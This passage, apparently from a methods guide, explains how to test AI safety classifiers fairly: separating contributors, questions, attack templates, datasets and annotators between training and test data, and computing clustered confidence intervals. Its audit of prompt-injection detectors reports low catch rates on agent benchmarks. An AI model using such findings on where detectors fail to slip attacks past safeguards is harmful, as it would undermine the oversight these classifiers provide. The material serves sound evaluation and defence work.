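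Del Pup and colleagues first left out one person at a time and used that person's data both to decide when to stop training and to test the network. On the Parkinson's task, a large network called DeepConvNet had a median accuracy of 100%, and a much smaller one, ShallowConvNet, had 99%. When they used different people for stopping and testing, DeepConvNet fell to about 82% and ShallowConvNet to about 88%. The wrong network therefore ranked higher in the flawed test, even though neither network was trained on the test person's data.

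Choosing thresholds on the test data raises the same problem. *FETA* reports a mean EER of 8.7% with thresholds chosen on the test data, and an error rate of 10.2% with thresholds chosen on the training data. Training data are not ideal either, because a classifier may score people it has trained on differently from new people.

Nested cross-validation solves this by rotating people through all three roles of training, deciding when to stop training, and testing. For datasets of 21 to 50 people, Del Pup and colleagues recommended leaving out one person at a time for testing, dividing the rest into ten groups, and using each group in turn to decide when to stop. For a safety classifier, the same group could also be used to set the threshold. With 40 contributors, this means training 400 classifiers, ten for each person left out.

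Varoquaux advised against testing on one person at a time, because such a small test set gives a poor measure of error, and recommended testing on 10% to 20% of the data. A developer could do this by dividing the 40 contributors into five groups of eight, with one group for testing, one for setting the threshold and three for training. Each of the five test groups can be paired with four different threshold groups, so there are 20 classifiers to train. The table compares the two designs for the invented dataset.

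| For each classifier | One test person at a time | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| People for training | 35 or 36 | 24 |
| People for setting the threshold | 3 or 4 | 8 |
| Harmless prompts for setting the threshold | 150 or 200 | 400 |
| People for testing | 1 | 8 |
| Classifiers to train in all | 400 | 20 |

The groups of eight suit a developer who wants a low false positive rate (FPR). With a target FPR of 1%, the developer can allow four false positives among 400 harmless prompts, but only one or two among 150 or 200. But each classifier then trains on a third fewer people. If that matters more, the developer can leave out fewer people and accept a less reliable threshold.

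In any design, a developer has to repeat every step that learns from the data for each classifier, using only that classifier's training group. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* gives the example of selecting features before splitting the data, which lets information from the test data into training. Choosing which known harmful prompts a safety classifier stores for comparison could have the same effect if done before the split.

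Even a careful rotation of test people leaves one source of bias. Saeb and colleagues pointed out that the developer has seen the test people's data, even though the algorithm may not have been trained on it, and may adjust the design after seeing the results. They suggested isolating the test people's data from the beginning or running a preregistered replication, in which the team commits to its methods before collecting new data.

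Isolating the test people is also the only one of these designs that would satisfy clause 7.4.2 for a classifier a company intends to release. Nested cross-validation tests a training method, and if the company then trains the final version on all 40 people, none of them can be in the test crew for that version. The company could instead divide the contributors once, for instance into 24 for training, eight for setting the threshold and eight for a single final test. A company that already has a classifier trained on other people's data could use 20 contributors to set the threshold and 20 to test it.

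Dividing the contributors only once is risky when the test includes just eight people. Suppose again that the classifier misses every harmful prompt from two of the 40 contributors and no others, for an FNR of 5%. If the developer chooses the eight test people at random, there is a 64% chance that the test includes neither of those two and shows an FNR of zero, a 33% chance that it includes one and shows 12.5%, and a 4% chance that it includes both and shows 25%.

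## For prompts and attacks, what has to be kept apart?

The biometric rule separates people because samples from one person resemble each other. Prompts can also resemble each other because they ask the same question, use the same template or come from the same dataset. If related prompts are in both the training and test data, a classifier can score well by learning what they have in common.

| What the items share | What a classifier could learn from it |
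|---|---|
| Writer | Habits of spelling, punctuation and topic |
| Question | That this particular request is harmful |
| Attack template | The fixed wording around the request |
| Source dataset | Formatting, such as email headers |
| Annotator (the person who labels the items) | One person's idea of where harm begins |

Whether a developer should keep writers, questions or templates apart depends on what will be new when the classifier is in use. A public chatbot's filter will receive messages from new writers every day, and many of those messages will contain new questions or templates.

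### Writers

The clearest evidence about writers comes from hate speech detectors. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined two detectors with reported F1 scores, which combine precision and the true positive rate, of 93% and 94%. The developers of both had used the same collection of about 16,000 tweets. Two accounts wrote 65% of the hateful tweets in it, with one writing 44% of the sexist tweets and the other 96% of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program could reach an F1 of 87% just by recognising those two accounts and labelling everyone else's tweets harmless.

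Keeping each account's tweets entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set gave the detectors F1 scores of 44% and 35%. Separating the accounts explains only part of the drop from the original scores, which were also inflated by other mistakes, such as duplicating hateful tweets before the split, so the same tweet could appear on both sides. Correcting those mistakes alone reduced the scores to 73% and 80%. The test on new accounts also merged racist and sexist tweets into one class, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

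In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) ran one of the two detectors on three collections, splitting each once by tweet and once by account for a like-for-like comparison.

| Collection | F1, split by tweet | F1, split by account |
|---|---|---|
| The original tweets | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| A second collection | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| A mixture, with at most 250 tweets per account in each class | 82.0% | 75.7% |

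The gap seems to depend on how many of the hateful tweets come from a few accounts. In the second collection, 566 accounts wrote the 1,118 hateful tweets, about two each, so recognising any one account could do little to improve the detector's score. Part of the 19-point fall for the original tweets may also come from the use of F1, which includes precision, and precision depends on how common hate is in the test group. One account wrote so many of the sexist tweets that splitting by account leaves most test groups with few of them.

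Chaudhry and Lease also gave the detector each author's recent tweets, which resembles biometric enrolment. On the original collection, this appeared to raise F1 by 7.3 points when they split the data by tweet, but only by 2.5 when they split it by account. On the second collection, it made almost no difference.

Collections of prompts can be just as concentrated among a few writers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models, and about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. No one appears to have measured the writer effect in classifiers of such prompts. The results for tweets range from 1 to 19 points, too widely to support a good estimate for a set of prompts by 40 people.

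Measuring it would require a record of who wrote what. *Hateful Messages* (2023), a collection of teenagers' conversations on the chat platform Discord, attaches an author number to every message, and 85 of its 249 authors wrote 90% of the hate speech. But when Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a hate-speech competition which tweets shared an author, the organisers refused to say, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. For recruited contributors, an arbitrary number for each person would be enough to split the data without publishing anyone's name.

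Researchers outside AI safety have studied recruited writers more closely. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used three collections of language-understanding questions written by 84, 132 and 380 crowdworkers. They called the crowdworkers annotators, although they wrote the text as well as labelling it. A language model learned to recognise the most prolific writers in the two smaller collections but struggled with those in the largest.

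Geva and colleagues then withheld five writers at a time from training and compared accuracy on those writers' questions with accuracy on a random set of questions of the same size. In the smallest collection, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers. In the other two collections, it was lower in about half the cases.

To check whether a new writer's questions were harder, the team moved between 10% and 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. In the two smaller collections, this raised accuracy on that writer's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not inherently difficult. In the largest collection, with about 400,000 examples, it made little difference. A developer with 40 contributors could run the same check by adding a few of a test contributor's prompts to the training data and seeing whether the classifier then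 catches more of the rest.

### Questions and templates

Test sets often contain many versions of one question. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise harmful chatbot replies. They put 9,968 prompts to 16 language models, using several attack techniques, and obtained 563,216 prompt-reply pairs, about 57 for each original prompt.

A random split could put one model's reply to a question in the training data and another model's reply to the same question in the test data. The classifier could then learn which questions tend to produce harmful replies without judging the replies themselves. Jeon and colleagues therefore kept all replies to the same question on the same side of the split, whatever the model or attack technique. They also kept the proportion of harmful replies similar in each part. They did not report results for a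 random split, so the paper does not show how much difference grouping by question made.

The same method would suit SAFE-Teen, where all the conversations that descend from one clinician's scenario belong on the same side.

Attack templates can leak between the reference and test sets even when the questions differ. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the jailbreak detector MTK missed nearly every SAA prompt on Llama-3 until its reference set included prompts in that style, after which it caught them all. A random split with SAA prompts on both sides would therefore have hidden an almost complete failure on a template the detector hadn't seen.

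### When writers and questions cross

Suppose the developer of the invented 40-contributor dataset gave everyone the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless questions and asked each person to put them in their own words. Training on 32 people and testing on the other eight would keep the contributors apart, but for every test prompt, the training data would contain 32 other versions of the same question. A classifier could do well on the test by learning the 50 harmful questions and still miss a harmful question that wasn't among them.

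To test on new people and new questions at the same time, the developer can withhold eight contributors and ten of the harmful questions. This divides the 2,000 harmful prompts into four blocks, and the harmless prompts divide in the same way.

| Contributors | Questions | Harmful prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 in training | 40 in training | 1,280 | Training |
| 8 new | The same 40 | 320 | Shows the effect of new people |
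| The same 32 | 10 new | 320 | Shows the effect of new questions |
| 8 new | 10 new | 80 | Main test |

The developer cannot train on either block of 320 without exposing the classifier to the test people or the test questions, but can still use both blocks to find out why a classifier fails. If it misses 3% of prompts from new people on familiar questions but 12% of prompts from familiar people on new questions, the developer should probably write more questions before recruiting more people.

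A main test of 80 prompts is small. The developer can enlarge it by dividing the contributors into five groups of eight and the questions into five groups of ten, then withholding each combination of one contributor group and one question group in turn. This requires training 25 classifiers and puts every harmful prompt in the main test exactly once. Each classifier trains on 1,280 harmful prompts, compared with 1,600 if the developer separated only the contributors.

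The problem is easier to avoid when collecting the data. The developer could give each group of eight contributors its own 50 harmful questions, 250 in all. Withholding one group would then withhold its questions too, leaving 1,600 harmful prompts for training and 400 for testing. But if the classifier did badly on one group, the developer couldn't tell whether the people or the questions were responsible.

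When overlaps are accidental, another option is to merge groups that share any material. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector of malicious prompts, describes this design. Two texts belong to the same group if they come from the same parent prompt or if their sets of five-character sequences overlap by about 80%. Links chain, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three go on the same side of the split. The vendor uses this grouped split only as a check, and its headline results come from a split that ignores the groups.

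Merging works well when few prompts overlap, but chains of overlaps quickly link many contributors. If 40 pairs of near-identical prompts each linked two of the 40 contributors at random, the chains would typically join about 30 people into one group. If everyone answered the same questions, a developer who merged by question and contributor would have a single group and could not split the data. When there are only a few accidental duplicates, it is simpler to keep the split by contributor and delete from the training data any prompt that nearly matches a test prompt. Matching by characters also misses paraphrases and translations, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge.

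### Holding out a whole dataset

Developers often combine public datasets that differ in format and method of collection. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how classifiers perform on a dataset that was not in their training data. The experiment used 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious, and classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, where items from every dataset were in both the training and test sets, with training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

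With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out. Across four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under ordinary cross-validation. On six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points higher, depending on the dataset, when the classifier had trained on other items from the same dataset.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that each item came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features that a second network had extracted from the activations, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations behind the main results. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. This is identity confounding with a dataset in place of a person. It doesn't explain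 the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points in five datasets that contained a substantial share of both classes.

A new dataset can bring unfamiliar attacks and a different definition of "malicious", so the gap does not measure how much a classifier relies on recognising datasets. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better also failed to close it.

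The AUC may exaggerate the gap. A dataset with only one class has no AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets, though a separately trained classifier had scored each one. If one of those classifiers gave higher scores to everything, the pooled AUC could fall even though each classifier ranked its own items well.

But withholding one dataset can be too lenient a test if a similar one remains in the training data. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin withheld one at a time and 44.6% when neither was in the training data.

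A developer whose only data come from 40 contributors cannot hold out a dataset, because everyone had the same instructions and recruiter, however carefully the developer splits the people and questions. The developer would need a second dataset collected by someone else, or a sample of real traffic. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on randomly drawn tweets and found that academic test sets largely overestimated the detectors' performance.

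### An audit of published detectors

The people who choose a classifier often didn't build it and may not know what its developers trained it on. In October 2026, Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 published detectors of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Only two had enough public training data to audit.

One of the two, PIGuard, had the best result on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants attacks in emails, tables and computer code. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%. On AgentDojo, which simulates the tools an agent uses, it caught 2.1% at the same FPR.

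BIPIA has separate sets of attacks for training and testing. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for exact copies of attacks from both sets and of the harmless material around them.

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| All attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Harmless emails | 31% |
| Harmless code | 22% |

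The 95.1% is for attacks from the test half, so PIGuard had a fair test by the usual standard. Including attacks from the training half raised the figure only to 97.9%. But the training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so PIGuard had been trained on the same kinds of attack in the same kinds of document. Clause 7.4.2 excludes whole people, and the equivalent here would be to exclude all of BIPIA from a test of PIGuard.

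Another of Liu's experiments suggests that the form of the input matters more than the wording of the attack. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, but as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in product names in a simulated shop's records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the planted examples that used an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that used one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but the results show no sign that having seen the wording helped. A split that kept only the attack strings apart would therefore do little to make the BIPIA result more realistic.

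The other audited detector, Horizon-Labs, had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched parts of its training data and found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks, but those parts did contain documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Training on realistic inputs is good practice, and it does not make a test misleading if the classifier will receive similar inputs in use.

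Liu's searches detected only exact copies, so the real overlap could be larger. The thresholds were set using the same harmless items as the test, which favours every detector.

### Annotators

Annotators are also a small group whose habits can affect a test, because people judge harm differently. A classifier can learn one annotator's opinions just as it can learn one writer's style.

Sometimes the writer is also the annotator. Ganguli and colleagues asked each crowdworker to choose the more harmful of two replies, but did not define harm. Splitting such data by contributor also separates the annotators. In other projects, such as MindGuard, a different group supplies the labels, so splitting by writer would leave the same few annotators' judgements on both sides of the split.

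A single annotator can have a lot of influence. In the collection that Arango and colleagues re-examined, the researchers who compiled the tweets also labelled them, and one outside reviewer checked the hateful ones. Most of the disagreements were about sexism, and nearly all of those tweets ended up in the harmless class. In the second collection that Chaudhry and Lease used, at least three annotators labelled each tweet. A majority chose "hate" for 5% of the tweets, but the choice was unanimous for only 1.3%, about a quarter of that 5%. About 70% of the majority decisions for "offensive" were unanimous. Disagreement also arises over language model replies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 participants made 82 attempts to get harmful replies from a model, and 14 of the results were classed as ambiguous.

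Suppose two annotators, A and B, each label all 4,000 prompts in the invented dataset. Each calls 2,000 of them harmful, but they disagree on 240, half in each direction. A classifier that copied A perfectly would have an FNR and FPR of zero when scored against A's labels, but 6% for both against B's. If A labelled both the training and test data, a reader would see a perfect result and could not tell that another qualified person would count 240 errors.

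Using automated judges does not remove the problem. Jeon and colleagues took the majority vote of seven judges, whose agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the replies that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful cut the data by 45.4% and raised agreement to about 0.81. Filtering their outside test set in a similar way raised one classifier's F1 from 0.547 to 0.800.

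Jeon and colleagues concluded that noisy labels were a main limit on performance. But removing disputed replies also removes many of the hardest ones, so the classifier would probably have scored higher on the filtered set even if every label had been correct. Several of the judges also appeared in the comparison on the filtered set, where the selection method guaranteed them 100% precision. A developer who filters a test set this way should also report results for the full set, as Jeon and colleagues did.

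A developer with few annotators could have one group label the training data and another label the test. If both groups work from the same written policy, a higher error rate against the second group's labels may mean that the policy is unclear or that the classifier has learned the first group's habits. If several people label every test prompt and the developer publishes each person's labels separately, readers can calculate the FNR and FPR against each person's labels.

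## How much can a few dozen contributors show?

Testing on new people removes one source of bias from an error rate, but the rate still depends on which people took part. An annex to the ISO/IEC standard explains how to estimate the resulting uncertainty.

### The Rules of 3 and 30

Suppose a classifier catches all 2,000 harmful prompts in the invented dataset. Its true FNR may still be above zero, because a classifier that misses one prompt in 10,000 would usually get the same result. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no misses in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this Rule of 3, a tester who sees no errors in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 3/n, which is 0.15% for 2,000 prompts.

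The Rule of 30 applies to tests that do produce errors. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For example, 30 misses in 3,000 independent prompts give an FNR of 1%, and the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. A count of k rare errors typically varies by about √k, which is 1/√k of the count. For 90% confidence, this share is multiplied by 1.645, which gives 30% when k is 30. Getting within 10% takes about 260 errors, and getting within 50% takes 11. MindGuard's test set has about 42 unsafe messages, so a classifier would have to miss most of them to produce 30 misses.

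ISO/IEC warned that both rules overstate confidence in biometric results because they assume a single source of variation. People also differ from one another, so 2,000 prompts from 40 people are not 2,000 independent trials.

At the opposite extreme, a tester could count each person as one trial, which the contributor wins if the classifier misses most of their harmful prompts. If none of the 40 contributors wins, solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 5% gives p = 7.2%, so up to about 7% of similar people might still beat the classifier. The same clean result therefore bounds the miss rate at 0.15% if the prompts are independent, but allows for a much larger share of people who could get most of their harmful prompts through.

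Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discussed how to choose the unit to count. An expert who sends a chatbot a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Kaur also cited Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and a reader cannot work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

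### Allowing for who wrote each prompt

The annex gives a formula for the variance of an error rate when each person supplies several items. Suppose n people each write m harmful prompts, and the classifier misses aᵢ of those by person i. That person's miss rate is aᵢ/m, and the overall FNR, p, is the average of the n individual rates. If the people are independent of one another, the variance of their average is the variance of the individual rates divided by n:

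v = Σ(aᵢ/m − p)² / (n(n − 1))

Expanding the square, and using the fact that the individual rates add up to np, gives the standard's formula (B.4):

v = (Σaᵢ² / (m²n) − p²) / (n − 1)

The formula uses only each person's total, so it works no matter how strongly one person's prompts resemble each other. An approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96√v.

If a classifier misses 100 of 2,000 prompts, its miss rate p is 5%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a variance of p(1 − p)/2,000 and a confidence interval of 4.0% to 6.0%. ISO/IEC noted that testers have sometimes misused this simpler formula by entering the total number of attempts when each person made several.

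If 30 people have one miss each and 10 have seven each, the squared counts add up to 30 × 1 + 10 × 49 = 520. With n = 40 and m = 50, the first term in the bracket is 520/100,000, or 0.0052. Subtracting 0.0025 and dividing by 39 gives a variance of 0.000069, nearly three times the variance for independent prompts. The table also shows the result if two people account for all 100 misses.

| Who has the 100 misses | Variance compared with independent prompts | Equivalent number of independent prompts | 95% interval |
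|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts treated as independent | 1 | 2,000 | 4.0% to 6.0% |
| 30 people with 1 each, 10 with 7 | 2.9 | 686 | 3.4% to 6.6% |
| 2 people with 50 each | 51 | 39 | −1.8% to 11.8% |

The second column is the design effect, and the third is the effective sample size, which is 2,000 divided by the design effect. In the last row, 2,000 prompts give about as much information as 39 independent prompts, because knowing whether the classifier missed one of a person's prompts is enough to predict the results for the other 49. The interval extends to impossible negative error rates because the normal approximation is symmetrical, while the real uncertainty about a low error rate is not.

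A narrow interval can also mislead if the prompts have more in common than their writer. Suppose all 40 people reworded the same 50 harmful questions, and the classifier missed every version of two questions and half the versions of a third. Each person then has two or three misses, and the formula gives an interval of 4.7% to 5.3%. But grouping the same misses by question gives −0.8% to 10.8%, because nearly all the variation is between questions. A tester whose contributors shared questions should calculate both intervals and report at least the wider one.

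### More people or more prompts?

When everyone writes the same number of prompts, m, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between people. In the example with 30 and 10 people, ρ is only about 0.04, but m − 1 is 49, so the variance nearly triples.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for contributors to safety classifiers, and it varies widely between other kinds of test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of questions about industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9. That gives a design effect of about 40 and increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that adjusting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error (the square root of the variance) on DROP, which has 9,622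 questions about 588 passages of text, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller recommended reporting the number of clusters (here, contributors) next to the number of questions. When each person contributes the same number of prompts, the adjusted formula is almost identical to the biometric one. For 40 people, it gives a variance about 39/40 as large.

The correlation determines whether a developer should recruit more people or ask each person for more prompts. The table is based on an assumed FNR of 5% and ρ of 0.1.

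| People | Harmful prompts each | Total | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 |

The first few prompts from each person are very useful, but going from ten to fifty adds little. No number of prompts from the same 40 people could get the margin below 2.1 points, because the error from differences between people shrinks only as more people are added. ISO/IEC said that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts, and required the crew to be as large as practicable. But it also pointed out that inviting existing participants back is much cheaper than recruiting new ones. For the same money, several attempts per person often give a more precise result than one attempt each from slightly more people. Collecting the attempts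 on different days can also make them less alike.

The design effect can change with the threshold, so a tester has to calculate it separately for each operating point. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) compares sampling whole documents with sampling individual sentences in an experiment on 946 documents. Sampling documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 3.1 when 80% of scores fell below the threshold, but by only 1.6 when 95% did.

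When there are no misses, a tester cannot estimate the strength of the correlation from the data and has to assume a value. Kaur recommended a beta-binomial model for these cases, in which each person has their own miss rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. With 40 people, 50 prompts each and a ρ of 0.1, a test with no misses bounds the FNR at about 0.4% under this model. Putting the effective sample size of 339 into the Rule of 3 gives 0.9%. Kaur described that shortcut as a rough approximation, since effective sample size is based on variance, not on the chance of seeing no errors.

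### Goats, lambs and wolves

Biometric researchers have names for people with unusual error rates. Doddington and colleagues, whose work the standard cites, called people "goats" if a system often fails to recognise them, "lambs" if it often mistakes other people for them, and "wolves" if it often mistakes them for other people.

A safety classifier can have something like goats, people whose harmful prompts it often misses, and the developer should worry about them most. People whose harmless prompts often trigger false alarms are a little like wolves, since both produce false positives. A classifier that stores no references has no equivalent of lambs.

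Finding goats requires enough prompts from each person. If the classifier misses every contributor's prompts at the same 5% rate, someone who writes 50 harmful prompts will have 2.5 misses on average, but the chance that at least one of 40 such people has seven or more is still 38%. One contributor with seven misses is therefore weak evidence of a goat, while ten such contributors would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

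Small groups can also miss goats. If 5% of the people who will use a chatbot are goats, a random group of 40 has a 13% chance of including none. For ten people, as in MindGuard, the chance is 60%. Groups this small are common in research on systems that identify people or their gestures. *Recruit Until It Fails* (Sugrim, Liu and Lindqvist, 2019) surveyed 30 such systems and found that 23 had been tested on 20 people or fewer, with a median of 12. The study also built several systems from public datasets, and one system's accuracy fell by more than 35% as the number of people rose from 20 to 250. That drop does not apply directly to safety classifiers, because telling people apart gets harder with every person added, while a safety classifier always has the same two categories, harmful and harmless.

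The calculations for goats and all the intervals here assume that contributors are a random sample of the people of interest. Psychologists playing patients don't meet that assumption.

### Resampling people

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming that error rates follow a normal distribution. For the invented dataset, a program draws 40 people at random from the original 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the prompts by each person drawn, calculates the FNR and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. ISO/IEC recommended at least 1,000 repetitions for a 95% interval and 5,000 for a 99% interval.

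A hierarchical bootstrap draws people with replacement, then draws prompts with replacement from each person drawn. The standard's example for false matches does the same, with an extra step for the references. Drawing individual prompts instead of people would treat prompts by the same writer as unrelated and make the interval too narrow.

When two people have all 100 misses, resampling people gives an interval of 0% to 12.5%. This no longer includes negative rates, but zero is impossible too, because the classifier has already missed 100 prompts. The lower end is zero because 13% of the samples leave out both of those people. If the original test had no misses, every sample would have an FNR of zero, and the interval would be 0% to 0%.

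*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how badly resampling works when there are few groups to resample. It used a language model's answers to school maths problems generated from templates, drawing 100 problems at a time. The table shows how often intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so.

| Templates × problems from each | Problems treated as independent | Bootstrap by template |
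|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling templates is much better than treating the problems as independent, but with ten templates the intervals still miss the true score too often. On a set of programming tasks, resampling the two repositories that supplied 40 tasks gave intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time. A test with forty contributors is closer to the upper rows of the table, but a test group of eight, as in one of the earlier cross-validation designs, would be at the bottom. The correlation between results from the same source also matters, and templates explained about three quarters of the variation in these maths results.

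### Better intervals for small groups

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) studies almost exactly this problem, with texts by 5 to 50 people. The simulated classifier was right 90% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied enough between people to give a ρ of about 0.1. A Wilson interval with two adjustments was among the best methods.

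A Wilson interval contains the true error rates that are compatible with the data, so it never includes impossible values. When the observed rate is low, the interval extends further above it than below it. The first adjustment replaces the number of texts with the effective sample size. The second multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², because a small group gives only a rough estimate of how much people vary. Here t comes from the t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. For 40 people, t is 2.02, which reduces the effective sample size by about 6%. For ten people, t is 2.26 and the reduction is 25%.

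For the case with 30 and 10 people, this gives an interval of 3.6% to 7.0%, slightly higher than the normal interval. When two people have all the misses, it gives 1.3% to 17.2%. This is close to the exact binomial interval for two failures among 40 independent people, 0.6% to 16.9%, as expected when each person amounts to a single trial. The developer can say little more than that the FNR is probably between 1% and 17%.

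Anglin also tested a repair for the bootstrap. Before resampling, the program adds an imaginary person with one correct result and one error, so that even a perfect test leaves some uncertainty. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from the repaired hierarchical bootstrap contained the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% for resampling whole people with the same repair. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical version's intervals were too wide. A developer with 40 contributors and 50 harmful prompts each would probably do well with either the hierarchical version or the adjusted Wilson interval.

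A Bayesian model is another option. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argued against using normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Even with 100 independent questions, normal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For questions in related groups, they used a beta-binomial model that estimates the overall success rate and the variation between groups together. Of the methods they compared, only this one produced intervals that contained the true value as often as intended at every sample size.

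That comparison favours the Bayesian model somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and assumptions they used to analyse it. They also did not test anything like the adjusted Wilson interval, because they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for grouped questions.

Econometricians have developed their own corrections for small numbers of groups. CR2 enlarges the estimated variance. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every group but randomly flips the signs of whole groups' deviations from the average. Qiu noted that both help but still depend on the groups in the sample. If none of the 40 contributors is a goat, no correction can show how many goats there are elsewhere.

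Qiu's own method estimates ρ from other data and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. In the maths experiment, a pilot with 15 other source questions raised the coverage for ten templates from about half to 93%. On the programming tasks, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten for planning how many repositories to include. A developer who has already tested several classifiers on prompts by many contributors could use those results to plan a smaller test. But Qiu found that ρ differed considerably between systems, so a value from an old classifier may not suit a new one. Estimates from very small pilots were also unreliable.

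### Contributors who wrote more than others

In the earlier example with unequal contributions, two people wrote 525 harmful prompts each and the other 38 wrote 25 each. The FNR was 11.5% when every prompt counted equally and 2.9% when every person counted equally.

The choice also affects the uncertainty. For unequal contributions, the annex gives an approximate variance, which simplifies to

v = n × Σ(aᵢ − p × mᵢ)² / ((n − 1) × M²)

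where mᵢ is the number of prompts by person i and M is the total. If the 19 misses among the 38 people came from 19 different writers, the interval around 11.5% is 5.0% to 17.9%. Two people wrote more than half the prompts, so the estimate depends mostly on them. Averaging the 40 individual rates and applying the simpler formula gives 1.5% to 4.3%.

The two intervals don't overlap because one describes the average prompt and the other the average contributor. ISO/IEC also cautioned against directly applying the formula for unequal contributions when the number of attempts is related to the error rate, as it is here.

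Weighting contributors equally adds a lot of noise when some wrote far fewer prompts than others for no relevant reason. Someone who wrote two prompts, for example, can only have a miss rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. Setting the same quota for everyone avoids the problem.

### Comparing two classifiers

A small group can sometimes show which of two classifiers is better even when it can't establish how good either one is. Suppose the first classifier misses all 100 prompts from two people. The second misses those and one prompt from each of 20 other people, for an FNR of 6%. The normal interval for the first runs from below zero to 11.8%, and the second's is about as wide, so comparing them suggests no clear difference.

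But the classifiers scored the same prompts, so the tester can subtract each person's miss rate under the first classifier from their rate under the second. The difference is 2 percentage points for 20 people and zero for the rest, including the two goats. These differences average 1 point, and the variance formula gives an interval of 0.7 to 1.3. Miller recommended paired comparisons for this reason and gave a version that allows for groups of related questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates paired and clustered statistics.

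With pairing, an apparent winner's lead can also turn out not to be statistically significant. In *DiagnosticIQ*, comparing the top two models question by question made the p-value about three times too small. With one result per rule, none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly.

### How many harmful items the AUC needs

An AUC can be imprecise even on a large test set if harmful items are rare. The AUC is the average share of harmless items that a harmful item outscores. Adding harmless items makes the share for each harmful item more accurate, but the average still covers the same few harmful items.

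MindGuard's best classifier had an AUC of 0.982 on about 42 unsafe messages and 1,092 safe ones. The standard error is 0.014 under a common approximation that treats the messages as independent. Doubling the number of unsafe messages would reduce it to 0.010, but doubling the number of safe ones would leave it at 0.014. The real uncertainty is probably greater because at most ten people wrote the unsafe messages. A tester can account for this by resampling people and recalculating the AUC each time.

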